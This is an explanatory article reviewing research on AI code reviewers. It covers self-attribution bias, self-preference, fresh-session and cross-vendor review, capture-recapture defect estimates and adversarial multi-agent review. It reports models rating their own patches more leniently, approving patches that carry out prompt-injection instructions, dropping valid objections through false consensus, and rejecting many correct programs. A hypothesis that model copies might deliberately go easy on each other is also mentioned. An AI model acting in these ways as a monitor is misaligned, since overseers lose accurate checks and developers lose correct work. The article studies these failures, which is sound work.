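Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the correctness ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests has a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with a tie counting as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

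In the baseline format, the AUROC was 0.99, so the ratings put about one pair in a hundred in the wrong order. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, which means the ratings misordered about eight and eleven pairs in a hundred. It is unclear which model produced these figures. The paper's text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, but the plot's caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code.

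General leniency would not by itself lower the AUROC, because adding a point to every rating leaves the order unchanged. It fell because failing patches gained more than passing ones. A made-up example with three patches of each kind shows the difference:

| | Ratings of passing patches | Ratings of failing patches | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New conversation | 8, 9, 9 | 2, 4, 5 | 1.00 |
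| Every rating rises by one | 9, 10, 10 | 3, 5, 6 | 1.00 |
| Failing patches gain more | 9, 9, 10 | 4, 6, 9 | 0.89 |

If the shop approves any patch rated 6 or higher, it makes no mistakes in the first row, one false pass in the second and two in the third. Raising the threshold to 7 fixes the problem in the second row. In the third, no threshold separates the correct patches from the failing ones. At 9 the shop still approves a failing patch, and at 10 it blocks two correct ones. Passing patches may gain less partly because their ratings are already close to the maximum, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

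The baseline figure of 0.99 may overstate how well models review code, because the models wrote each patch in one attempt and some of the failures may have been easy to spot. Even the best agent missed more than a quarter of the real bugs in CRBugBench. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the experiment, *Self Attribution Bias: When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, noticed that most of the models rated GPT-5's patches slightly lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, and wondered whether the tasks were too easy or the models were poor judges. The drop from 0.99 is better evidence about the effect of the conversation than the baseline is about the models' reviewing ability.

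### Approving unsafe patches

A rating affects a merge only if it leads to a verdict, so the approval decisions are closer to what a blocking check does. In one setting, Khullar and colleagues found that self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that implemented instructions from a prompt injection. Approvals rose most in the previous-turn format, which matches how a developer would naturally ask a coding agent to check work it has just finished.

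Every patch in this test was unsafe, so every approval was a false pass. A fivefold increase could mean a rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, and a team would respond very differently to each. Without safe patches, the test also can't be used to estimate how many false blocks the stricter baseline review would cause.

The planted comments may account for some of the increase. If they are still in the conversation when the model gives its verdict, they could influence the verdict as they did the code. This would still be a good reason to review in a fresh session, but that part of the increase would come from the attack rather than the model's bias toward its own patch.

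### Why naming the author changes little

Khullar and colleagues tested whether models are more lenient when told that they wrote the code. They kept an insecure patch in the user's message and changed only the stated author, which was the model itself, another model, or left unspecified. Each model's average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point of one another on the ten-point scale. The same models rated the risk much lower when the patch appeared in the conversation as their own earlier work. A team therefore gains little by telling a reviewer that someone else wrote the code if the conversation still shows the reviewer writing it.

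The reason for this difference is not settled. A sentence about who wrote the patch adds a claim to the prompt, while an earlier reply is part of the text the model is continuing. Models learn from many conversations in which an assistant's later replies agree with its earlier ones, so they may tend to approve a patch from their own earlier reply. One LessWrong commenter asked whether the bias comes from the steps that led to the patch or from having the patch in the conversation twice, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

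In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found a similar effect of position in a simpler setting. Tsui put the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then let the model continue. The questions ranged from simple sums to multi-step mathematics problems. On average, 14 open-source models that don't reason at length before answering reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the error was in their own reply. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of errors in the user's message would recover from about 28% of its own.

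The models were often able to correct the error but did not start. Adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer reduced the gap by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data, because most of the example conversations contain no words like "wait" or "however" that signal a correction, while data produced by reasoning models contain many.

Tsui's models were not asked to check their answers, whereas the models in *Self-Attribution Bias* were asked directly for a rating and were still too generous. Tsui's explanation also suggests that models trained to reason should do better, but more reasoning did not consistently help Claude Sonnet 4. The two effects may therefore have different causes, though a fresh session is a sensible remedy for both.

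### How a test on fixed examples can mislead

Companies usually test a reviewer's reliability by collecting a set of patches, establishing which ones are correct and measuring how well the reviewer separates them. If a model other than the reviewer wrote the patches, this test can miss self-attribution bias, even when it uses the same prompt format as the real system.

In the correctness test, the reviewer's AUROC on another model's patches was 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. On its own patches, the AUROC was 0.89 and 0.92, respectively. If a company chose an approval threshold by testing the reviewer on the other model's patches, it might see almost no false passes in the test but many more when the reviewer judged its own work.

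Khullar and colleagues had many models rate patches written by themselves and by each other. Ratings were higher when requested as a follow-up question than in a new conversation, but the increase was largest when the same model had written the patch, and there was often barely any change when a different model had. This counts against the idea that a follow-up question simply sounds less demanding, because that would make the reviewer more lenient towards all patches.

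The pattern was less clear outside code. Some models became more lenient about computer actions when the conversation falsely presented those actions as theirs. In a test with essays that the models had not written, seven of the ten models were on average harsher when the essay appeared as their own. A team therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount from every rating. It needs to test the reviewer on patches that the reviewer's own model wrote, in the format the team will use.

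The tests were also short. Khullar and colleagues did not study long agent sessions, in which the model may take hundreds of steps and the software may replace old parts of the conversation with summaries. They also did not test the separate hypothesis that copies of a model might deliberately be lenient with one another.

### A preference for one's own style

Self-attribution bias is easily confused with self-preference, in which a model favors its own output over someone else's. Tests of self-preference compare different texts, so a model could prefer its own text because of the style or because the text is better. In the self-attribution experiment, the text stays the same and only its place in the conversation changes.

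The best-known early study of self-preference, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), used summaries of articles. GPT-4 could pick its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time, and models trained to recognize their own summaries better also favored them more. Some later findings of self-preference were weaker than they first appeared. A judge may choose its own wrong answer simply because it judges hard questions badly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) accounts for this by checking how the same judge votes when the answer comes from another model. Only 51% of the earlier examples remained statistically significant, though these accounted for most of the self-preference measured.

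*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for self-recognition and self-preference in code. The models wrote solutions to short Python problems. The researchers then showed each model one solution at a time and asked whether it had written it. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on its own code and its accuracy on other models' code. The models scored between 49% and 58%, and guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 never identified a solution as its own, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast identified most solutions as their own, regardless of which model had written them.

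When choosing which of two solutions was their own, some models seemed to recognise their code very well. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 83.9% of the time when the other solution came from DeepSeek-V3, but only 31.5% of the time when it came from GPT-5. Most of the models tended to claim the longer solution as their own, and Haiku usually wrote more than DeepSeek-V3 and less than GPT-5.

Barkhordar and Thapa also asked models which of two solutions was better, without saying which model had written each. Haiku chose its own over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. Gemini, judging the same pairs as a neutral party, chose Haiku's 63.4% of the time, so about 12 percentage points of Haiku's preference could be favoritism. The researchers then removed comments, other documentation and type annotations, and gave local variables neutral names, without affecting whether the code worked. Haiku's extra preference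 for its own code disappeared. It had apparently favored well-documented code, which it tends to write.

These were mostly small models judging functions of about 7 to 20 lines, so stronger models reviewing whole pull requests might recognise their own code better. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to do this. Khullar and colleagues suggest that self-attribution bias is strongest on a model's own patches because the model recognises them in some way, but the models in *Style, Not Self* could hardly identify their own code when asked.

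One possibility is that a model responds to traces of its own style without being able to report them. The code does contain such traces, because a simple classifier trained on the solutions could usually identify the author even after the researchers had removed the documentation. Another possibility is that the conversation brings back the reasoning that produced the patch and the model finds it convincing again, which could happen even if the model doesn't recognise the code.

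The two biases have different remedies. Stripping out comments may reduce a reviewer's preference for a certain style, but it won't remove the bias that comes from still having the original conversation. A fresh session removes the conversation but leaves the code's style unchanged.

### What a fresh session removes

In a fresh session, the model doesn't see the earlier turns in which it proposed the patch and explained why it works, so those turns can't bias it toward approving the patch. In the baseline comparisons, Khullar and colleagues found little sign that models rated their own patches more leniently than other models' patches. The reviewer can still adopt the implementer's mistake from the pull request's description.

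Starting a new session may not help much in practice. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 10 code modules, 10 technical tutorials and 10 presentation scripts in Korean, each with five deliberate errors. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. F1 combines precision and recall into one score that is high only when both are high.

| Review by the same model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
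| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh session, item only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, item and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The difference between a fresh session and a single review in the same session is not statistically significant (p = 0.26). Song originally claimed that the fresh session was better, but withdrew the claim after excluding a same-session run whose records could not be verified. A fresh session did score significantly higher than a second review in the same session, so teams that keep asking an agent to look again may get worse reviews than they would from a fresh session. However, the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, which could account for some of the difference.

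Song's result is compatible with a large self-attribution bias. The bias is strongest when a model judges its own genuine attempts at a correct answer, but in this experiment the model inserted the errors deliberately. The experiment also measured how many errors the model found, not how generously it rated its work.

### What the same model still misses

A fresh session doesn't change what the model learned in training. If it learned the wrong rule for Python's `round`, it can still approve the shop's code even with no bias toward that code. Another set of slides from UT Austin recommends a fresh start for a reviewer anchored to the builder's explanation, and a different model for a blind spot that a family of models shares.

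Tsui also tested errors in mathematics and factual answers that models had made on their own and failed to correct. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so presenting the answer as someone else's was not enough for most of these errors. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the errors they missed, or failed to notice them for some other reason. These tests did not involve code review, where an agent that runs the program can learn something the model didn't know.

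OpenAI has compared its reviewer's performance on code written by people and by its own agent, Codex. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the coding agent and the reviewer as the same underlying model doing separate tasks. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Comments on Codex's code could have led to fewer changes because more of them were wrong, or because people who delegate the writing to an agent are less inclined to act on comments.

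In a separate test on issues already identified in OpenAI's codebase, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the issues in human-written code than in Codex's code. Its recall also fell faster on Codex's code when it had less computation for the review. Trębacz and colleagues still judge the reviewer "similarly effective" on both kinds of code, but acknowledge that they have no clean direct measurement.

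The test probably understates the problem of shared blind spots. The known issues came from human-confirmed comments by an earlier AI reviewer, so the test omits any defect in Codex's code that this reviewer missed. Defects in a shared blind spot are especially likely to be omitted. Trębacz and colleagues report no review of the same changes by a different model, so the lower recall on Codex's code may just mean that its bugs are harder for any reviewer to find. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compares same-model and cross-model review using planted errors.

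## Experiments that add a different model

A common remedy for a shared blind spot is to have another company's model review the code. OpenAI publishes a plug-in, which Song cites, that lets users of Anthropic's Claude Code have Codex review their code. Two experiments compare a mix of models with repeated reviews by one model. In the first, a different model found many more errors than a second review by the same model, but this may be because it was a better reviewer. In the second, mixing models made almost no difference.

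### Three outside reviewers

Song reused the 30 Korean code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts into which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted 150 errors. The outside reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Song treats as the strongest, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model reviewed every item three times without the original request and three times with it, which made six conditions and 540 review sessions. The four earlier conditions, in which Opus 4.6 reviewed its own work, supplied another 360 sessions, for a total of ten conditions and 900 sessions.

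| Reviewer, in a fresh session | Precision, item only | Recall, item only | F1, item only | F1, item and request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (same model) | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% | 24.0% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, no outside model's F1 differed significantly from the 28.6% that Opus 4.6 scored on its own work, but 30 items are too few to show that the models are equally good. Flash, the lightweight reviewer, showed no advantage from being a different model. It scored slightly below Opus 4.6 when both saw only the item and about the same when both also saw the request. Its findings were the most likely to match a planted error, but it found the fewest errors.

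### What a second review added

In the first run, Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, both working from the item alone. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 64 (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22).

But a single GPT-5.4 review had found 64 errors, as many as the two Opus 4.6 reviews together. Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews is a fairer test of mixing models, and Song could do this for 29 items containing 145 errors. The two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of these errors and the mixed pair found 82. This advantage of 4.1 percentage points is not significant (the confidence interval is −2.1 to 10.3), so mixing the models might help by a useful amount or not at all.

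The result also depends on which runs are paired. The three Opus 4.6 runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the best of them. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Opus 4.6 reviews found between 30% and 42.7%. Even the worst mixed pair found more errors than the best same-model pair, though these combinations reuse the same few runs. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total from 85 errors to 87.

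Only a third of the planted errors were in code, and the advantage of an outside reviewer was clearest on text. On the ten code modules, Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 40.7% when it reviewed its own work in a fresh session, while GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with the request and 29.8% without it. On the tutorials, all six outside conditions beat all four same-model ones. Song gives no confidence intervals for these breakdowns, and each covers only ten items.

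Outside models also made some mistakes because they were different. About 7% of their findings that matched no planted error flagged a feature or tool used by Opus 4.6 as nonexistent. This estimate comes from an unvalidated keyword search, but the cause is plausible because a reviewer's training data may predate a recent library. If that reviewer were a blocking check, it might stop a correct change.

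### Different findings and useful findings

Song measures the overlap between two reviewers with the Jaccard index, which is the number of errors that both found divided by the number that at least one found. In their first runs, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found 85 different errors in total, and both found 35 of them, which gives an index of 41.2%. Opus 4.6 alone found 21 of the other 50 errors, and GPT-5.4 alone found 29.

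Repeated reviews by one model overlapped more than reviews by different models. Overlap between pairs of sessions averaged 52.2% for Opus 4.6 and 59.3% for GPT-5.4, compared with 46.1% between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 36.5% between Opus 4.6 and Flash. In a small security audit of two C libraries, changing the model reduced overlap more than telling the same model to think like an attacker, a defender or an architect. But nobody checked whether the audit's findings were real, and overlap would also be low if the reviewers had invented different problems.

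A low index can also come from a reviewer that finds very little. Suppose reviewer A finds 50 defects and reviewer B finds only 10, all of which A also found. Their index is 20%, but B adds nothing. Reviewer C also finds 50, including 30 that A found. The index for A and C is 43%, and C adds 20 defects. Flash had the lowest overlap with Opus 4.6 and the lowest recall, so its low overlap is no reason to choose it. A team picking a second reviewer should count the real defects it finds that the first one missed.

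Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 caught 35 errors in common and missed 65 in common. If their misses were independent, models with the same recall would catch about 24 in common and miss about 54. Some errors were therefore hard for both, as the theory of correlated misses predicts, so the 41.2% doesn't mean that the two models miss errors independently, either.

### Doubts about the measurements

A script matched findings to planted errors, and nobody checked a sample of its results by hand. It awarded three points if the finding named the right line, up to four for keywords shared with the answer key, and one for the right type of error. Two points were enough for a match, so a finding that named the right line counted even if its complaint was wrong. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search for bugs, uses a stricter test. A model judges whether fixing the root cause of either the reported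 bug or the known bug would also fix the other.

Language may have affected the matching as well. The answer key was in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Opus 4.6 reviews in the first run were in English. Reviews in the other conditions were mostly in Korean. The script may therefore have missed correct findings by Opus 4.6, which would exaggerate the advantage of the mixed pair.

The records for the same-model reviews are poor. Claude Code transcribed the findings into files without keeping the raw output, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp. In the run that Song excluded, 92% of the descriptions appear word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song treats the remaining records as unverified. The GPT-5.4 reviews ran in an agent that could open files in its working directory, and there is no record of which directory that was. GPT-5.4 could therefore have read the answer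 key, although none of its findings mentions it. Song is also the sole author of both the study and the earlier experiment that supplied the items and same-model reviews.

The experiment's biggest limitation for studying shared blind spots is that its errors were planted. A model that treats Python's `round` as always rounding halves up won't plant that mistake, because it doesn't recognise it as one. The items may also contain genuine mistakes by Opus 4.6, but if GPT-5.4 found one, the scoring counted it as a false alarm. The experiment therefore measures how well two reviewers complement each other on known errors, not whether an outside model catches errors the author could not have recognised.

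Song tried the comparison on ReaLMistake, a public set of model responses with and without errors. For 649 faulty responses by GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, replacing one of two same-model reviews with one by Claude 3 Opus changed recall by half a point, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The reviews date from early 2024 and only labelled whole responses as right or wrong, so they are weak evidence about current code reviewers, but they show that the large gain on planted errors doesn't appear everywhere.

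### Three candidate reviews and one final list

Yang and colleagues tested mixed reviews on CRBugBench, which uses real bugs in real code. They had several agents review a change separately, and another agent, the orchestrator, combined these candidate reviews into one ranked list. The three candidates all came from GPT-5.6 Sol in one version, and from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in the other.

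The table shows the share of bugs found in the first five findings and, in the two columns before the last one, in the first finding alone. "Before" and "after" refer to bugs that people caught before or after the change was merged.

| Configuration | Before, first five | After, first five | Before, first only | After, first only | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one review | 65.6% | 49.0% | 43.5% | 29.6% | $1.77 |
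| Three candidates from GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.0% | 53.6% | 42.7% | 31.4% | $6.31 |
| Three candidates from different models | 66.8% | 52.8% | 45.7% | 32.4% | $6.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one review, comprehensive prompt | 71.3% | 54.0% | 45.3% | 30.2% | $1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one review | 70.0% | 46.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% | $1.76 |

At five findings, the mixed candidates did slightly worse than the candidates from one model. The gap was about six bugs out of 500 in the first group and four in the second, which could easily be chance. On the first finding alone, the mixed candidates did better by three points in the first group and one point in the second. A team whose check blocks only on the most severe finding would rank the two versions differently from a team that reads the whole list.

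The orchestrator seems to have discarded some correct findings. Opus 4.8 alone found 70% of the bugs that people caught before the merge, but the mixed version found only 66.8%. If one of the three candidates was an ordinary Opus 4.8 review, the orchestrator received more of these bugs from that candidate than it kept from all three. It also kept fewer findings when the candidates came from different models, 2.9 against 3.3 per review for bugs caught before the merge and 3.8 against 4.4 for the others. An orchestrator that trusts a finding more when several candidates report it would tend to drop those that only one model made. Those are exactly the findings for which a team would add a different model. (Yang and colleagues don't establish that the orchestrator worked this way.)

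Song's experiment lost no correct findings when combining the reviews, because a script with the answer key counted every planted error that either reviewer had matched. The 56.7% is therefore what a perfect combining step would keep. A real team, which has no answer key, can block a change whenever either reviewer objects, which keeps every correct finding but also every mistaken one. Or it can have an agent choose among the findings and accept that some correct ones will be lost.

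Reviewer strength also affects the two comparisons differently. In Song, the outside model found more errors than the author's model, so replacing an Opus 4.6 review with a GPT-5.4 review would have improved the pair even if using a different model didn't itself help. On CRBugBench, the models in the mix were closer in strength, but both additions were slightly weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol on bugs found after the merge, which put the mix at a small disadvantage. Two of the mix's three models also came from the same company, so it isn't a strong test of using different vendors.

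The cheapest improvement was a single GPT-5.6 Sol review with the comprehensive prompt, which at five findings beat both sets of three candidates for about a quarter of the price.

### Estimating the defects that nobody found

A team might also take a large overlap between two reviewers' findings as a sign that few defects are left. Biologists use this idea, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. They use the marked share of the second catch to estimate what share of the population they caught the first time.

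For code, suppose reviewer A finds 30 defects and reviewer B finds 25, with 20 in common. A found 20 of B's 25, or 80%. If B's findings are a fair sample of all the defects, then A's 30 are about 80% of the total:

```text
N  =  n_A × n_B / m  =  30 × 25 / 20  =  37.5
```

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of defects each reviewer found, m is the number both found, and N is the estimated total. Together the reviewers found 30 + 25 − 20 = 35 different defects, so about 2.5 should remain.

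Suppose there are also 20 defects that neither reviewer can see, for example because both misunderstand `round` in the same way. A still finds 30, B still finds 25, and they still have 20 in common. The estimated total stays at 37.5, which leaves 2.5 defects unfound, when there are really 22.5. The estimate would be the same with 2,000 such defects, because none of them affects any number in the formula.

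The estimate can also be badly wrong when every defect has some chance of being found. The table shows the formula's estimates for three pairs: the online shop's two reading agents, its reading agent and trial run, and the first reviews by Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in Song's experiment, where the number of planted errors is known.

| Pair of checks | Found by both | Estimated total | True total | Estimated to remain | Actually remaining |
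| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The shop's two reading agents | 579 | 822 | 1,000 | 21 | 199 |
| The shop's reading agent and trial run | 432 | 1,102 | 1,000 | 154 | 52 |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 35 | 102 | 150 | 17 | 65 |

The formula estimates fewer remaining defects when reviewers agree more. It therefore gives the most optimistic estimate for the two reading agents, which agree because they have the same weakness, and an overly pessimistic one for the reading agent and the trial run, which leave far fewer defects. The two reviews by Opus 4.6 would have been even more misleading than the mixed pair. They imply that 7 or 13 planted errors remained, depending on which of the model's weaker runs was the second review, when 86 did.

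### What happened with human inspectors

Software engineers tried this long before AI review. In 1972, Mills proposed planting artificial defects in a program and using the share that testers found to estimate how many real ones they had missed. Critics objected that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. Basin then replaced the planted defects with a second tester, and Eick and colleagues later applied the method to inspections. Eick's team didn't know how many defects their documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

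In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested capture-recapture against known defect totals. They used requirements documents that NASA professionals had inspected separately, and combined the results into simulated teams of different sizes. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough. With four or more, the better versions were those that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, and their median error was between 5% and 16%. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam attribute low estimates to assumptions that software inspections don't fully meet.

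El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, were more optimistic about teams of two. They measured both how far off the estimates were and how often an estimate led to the right decision about inspecting again. Suppose a document has 30 defects, the inspectors find 20, and the team wants to find at least 57% before moving on. An estimate of 24 defects would be wrong, but the team would still be right to move on, because 20 is more than 57% of either number. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 1,000 inspections in each of 48 settings and found that a version of the formula adjusted for small samples led to better decisions than never inspecting again.

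Every defect in that simulation had at least a small chance of being found, so it didn't cover complete blind spots. The method would also have given the wrong decision for Song's mixed pair, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The estimate implies that the pair had found 83% of the errors, enough to pass both of the simulation's thresholds, 57% and 70%. The pair had found 56.7%, just below the lower threshold.

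Some methods try to correct for reviewers who tend to find the same defects. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) reports that using the correlations among several inspectors improves the estimates. Two reviewers provide too little data to estimate a correlation. They produce three counts (defects found by A only, by B only and by both), and the basic formula already uses all three to estimate the total number of defects and each reviewer's chance of finding one. More reviewers would help with defects that are hard to find, but not with those that every reviewer is certain to miss.

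Using AI reviewers also means deciding which findings are real and which describe the same defect. In the example with 30 and 25 findings, suppose a script fails to match 5 of the 20 shared ones because the reviewers described them differently. The estimated total rises from 37.5 to 50. False positives also raise the estimate. If a careful count still suggests that many defects remain, a team has good reason to review the change again, but a low estimate is not a good reason to stop.

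### Whether to add another vendor's model

The evidence supports adding a strong reviewer from another vendor over having a weaker authoring model review its own work twice, but it doesn't show that changing vendors causes the improvement. A team that already uses the best available reviewer might gain as much from running it again, and the CRBugBench results suggest trying a more comprehensive prompt first because it costs much less.

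Some support for mixing models comes from outside code review. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of choosing among DeepSeek-V3.2's candidate answers to reasoning problems. A panel of other models chose better than DeepSeek-V3.2 did on all seven benchmarks. Where scores weren't already near the maximum, the panel usually also beat a majority vote among DeepSeek's own answers. But these models only had to agree on an answer, whereas code reviewers produce lists of different findings, and the most valuable one may be a bug that only one reviewer noticed.

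A team has a reasonable case for using a second vendor's model when it suspects that the author's model lacks some general knowledge, such as Python's rounding rule. The case is weaker for a rule that exists only inside the company, because an outside model has no better access to it, and a misleading description can affect both models. A team can check the benefit on its own past bugs by counting how many a second model adds to its current reviewer's findings, and comparing that with how many a second run of the better model adds. For code written by agents, the test should include real mistakes by the model that now writes the code. Some of these should be mistakes that people found or that caused failures in use, because a set of bugs found only by AI reviewers would leave out the ones they all miss.

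## Experiments with adversarial review, and the cost of rejecting correct code

A team can give one agent's review to a second agent and tell it to look for mistakes in the review, instead of combining separate reviews. This could remove unfounded objections before they block a merge, and models raise many of them. In one study, GPT-4o rejected between 26% and 88% of correct programs, depending on the benchmark and the prompt. But the second agent can accept a wrong argument or dismiss a correct objection.

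### How the protocol works

Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, describe a protocol with three agents, which they presented at workshops of ICML, a machine-learning conference. It has five steps:

1. The main agent writes the code, which then stays frozen while the other two agents discuss it.
2. A reviewer reads the request and the code, lists any bugs, and either approves or asks for changes.
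3. A critic reads the same material and the review. It says whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any, then agrees or disagrees with the review.
4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer responds with a revised review. They continue until they agree or have gone through five rounds.
5. If the reviewer found nothing and the critic agreed at once, the protocol accepts the code. Otherwise the main agent edits the code to address the review, and the new version goes back to the reviewer.

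The critic challenges the reviewer's findings and also looks for more faults in the code. People call both of these jobs adversarial review, and the results can't show which one helps. All three agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so this is same-model review, though the reviewer and critic worked in separate sessions.

### Better code or better reviews?

Qiu and Gill first had the main agent solve 105 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that runs hidden tests on the final program. They compared their protocol with simpler kinds of review and with MARS, in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent weighs their reviews.

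| Method | Agents | Problems solved | Hard problems solved, out of 57 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| The main agent reviews its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two separate reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

The lead over MARS is about five problems, too few to rule out chance at the usual 5% level even if Adversarial Review solved every problem that MARS did. The comparison also doesn't isolate the critic's effect, because the main agent edited its code only once in the setups with one or two reviewers, while Adversarial Review allowed repeated rounds of review and editing. A single reviewer with as many rounds might have done just as well.

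The protocol solved 75.2% of the 500 real problems from Python projects in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% without review. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the text fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for) as working without it.

One bug that Adversarial Review fixed was in the plotting library matplotlib, where clearing a chart lost some of its settings. MARS and the main agent working without review both added code to restore the settings afterwards, and both failed the hidden tests. The reviewer in Adversarial Review first made the same mistake, but the critic noticed it, even though both ran on the same model. The main agent then changed the step that was deleting the settings.

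In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, the discussion made the code worse. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a function separately, and the critic did not object that this was outside the task. The main agent then made unnecessary changes, and the code failed hidden tests that its version without review had passed.

These two benchmarks measure whether the final code works, not how many defects the reviewer finds or how many correct changes it would block. SWE-PRBench comes closer to measuring review. It uses GPT-5.2 to judge how well an agent's comments on 100 real pull requests match those of the human reviewers. Adversarial Review did worst, with an F1 of 0.457, compared with 0.495 for one reviewer, 0.501 for MARS and 0.503 for two reviewers. As with other benchmarks that compare agents with human comments, a valid objection that no person raised can count against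 the agent.

### False consensus

Qiu and Gill attribute the poor result partly to what they call false consensus, in which agents agree without enough evidence. In one pull request, the reviewer approved the change and the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer replied with an argument that cited no code, the critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. In another, the reviewer listed one real bug and several doubtful ones. The critic accepted them all and added another doubtful one, and the judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

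The protocol ends the discussion when the agents agree, so a confident reply can settle a dispute even if it is wrong. Qiu and Gill changed the instructions to make this harder. A critic that disagrees with a finding must now either cite code that contradicts it or state that it only has a doubt. The reviewer must answer a doubt by citing code that confirms or refutes the bug, and must include any bug that the critic adds. The critic can still agree, but the new instructions make it harder to drop an objection without evidence.

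With these instructions, F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. This may overstate the improvement, because Qiu and Gill wrote the instructions after studying failures on the same benchmark. They also didn't test the new instructions on SWE-bench Verified. The higher F1 could come from finding more of the bugs people had commented on, making fewer bad comments, or both.

Requiring evidence from the diff works for defects that the diff itself shows, such as an inverted condition. The loyalty change shows only a call to `round`, so a reviewer that correctly objects to the call can't prove from the diff that Python rounds 2.5 to 2. It would have to run the code or consult Python's documentation.

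False consensus can also produce a false block. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 agents, including some assigned to refute findings, that unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. Monperrus would require agents to agree before a merge, and that agreement is safer if they review separately, because none can then persuade another to drop an objection.

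### When the critic dismisses a correct finding

A critic can also reject a correct finding because it has the same misconception as the implementer. The online shop's reading agent catches 630 of the 700 visible defects and 60 of the 300 that need outside knowledge. Suppose a critic with the same strengths and weaknesses confirms 90% of the visible findings and 20% of the others. It keeps 567 of the visible findings and 12 of the others, so the shop loses 16% of its correct findings overall, but 80% of those that need outside knowledge. Real critics may do better, because it is easier to confirm a bug that someone has pointed out than to find it.

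*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) describes an instruction file for coding agents that mentioned a folder that didn't exist. A human reviewer had pointed out the error, but the AI reviewer OpenCode listed the description of the folders among the file's strengths. OpenCode was reviewing the file, not the human's objection, but an agent that thought the description was accurate would be a poor judge of that objection.

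*Multi-Agent Adversarial Code Review*, a practitioner's account of a system used on more than 500 pull requests, shows how hard it is to check an AI reviewer's accuracy. A second agent defends the code against each finding, then rules the finding valid, invalid or ambiguous. Across nine pull requests, it ruled 101 findings valid, 8 invalid and 3 ambiguous. The account counts the 8 invalid findings as false positives, a rate of about 7%. This rate depends on the second agent's verdicts, so it would fall if the agent wrongly confirmed more findings. People check about 10% of the dismissed findings each week, but the account mentions no such check on the confirmed ones.

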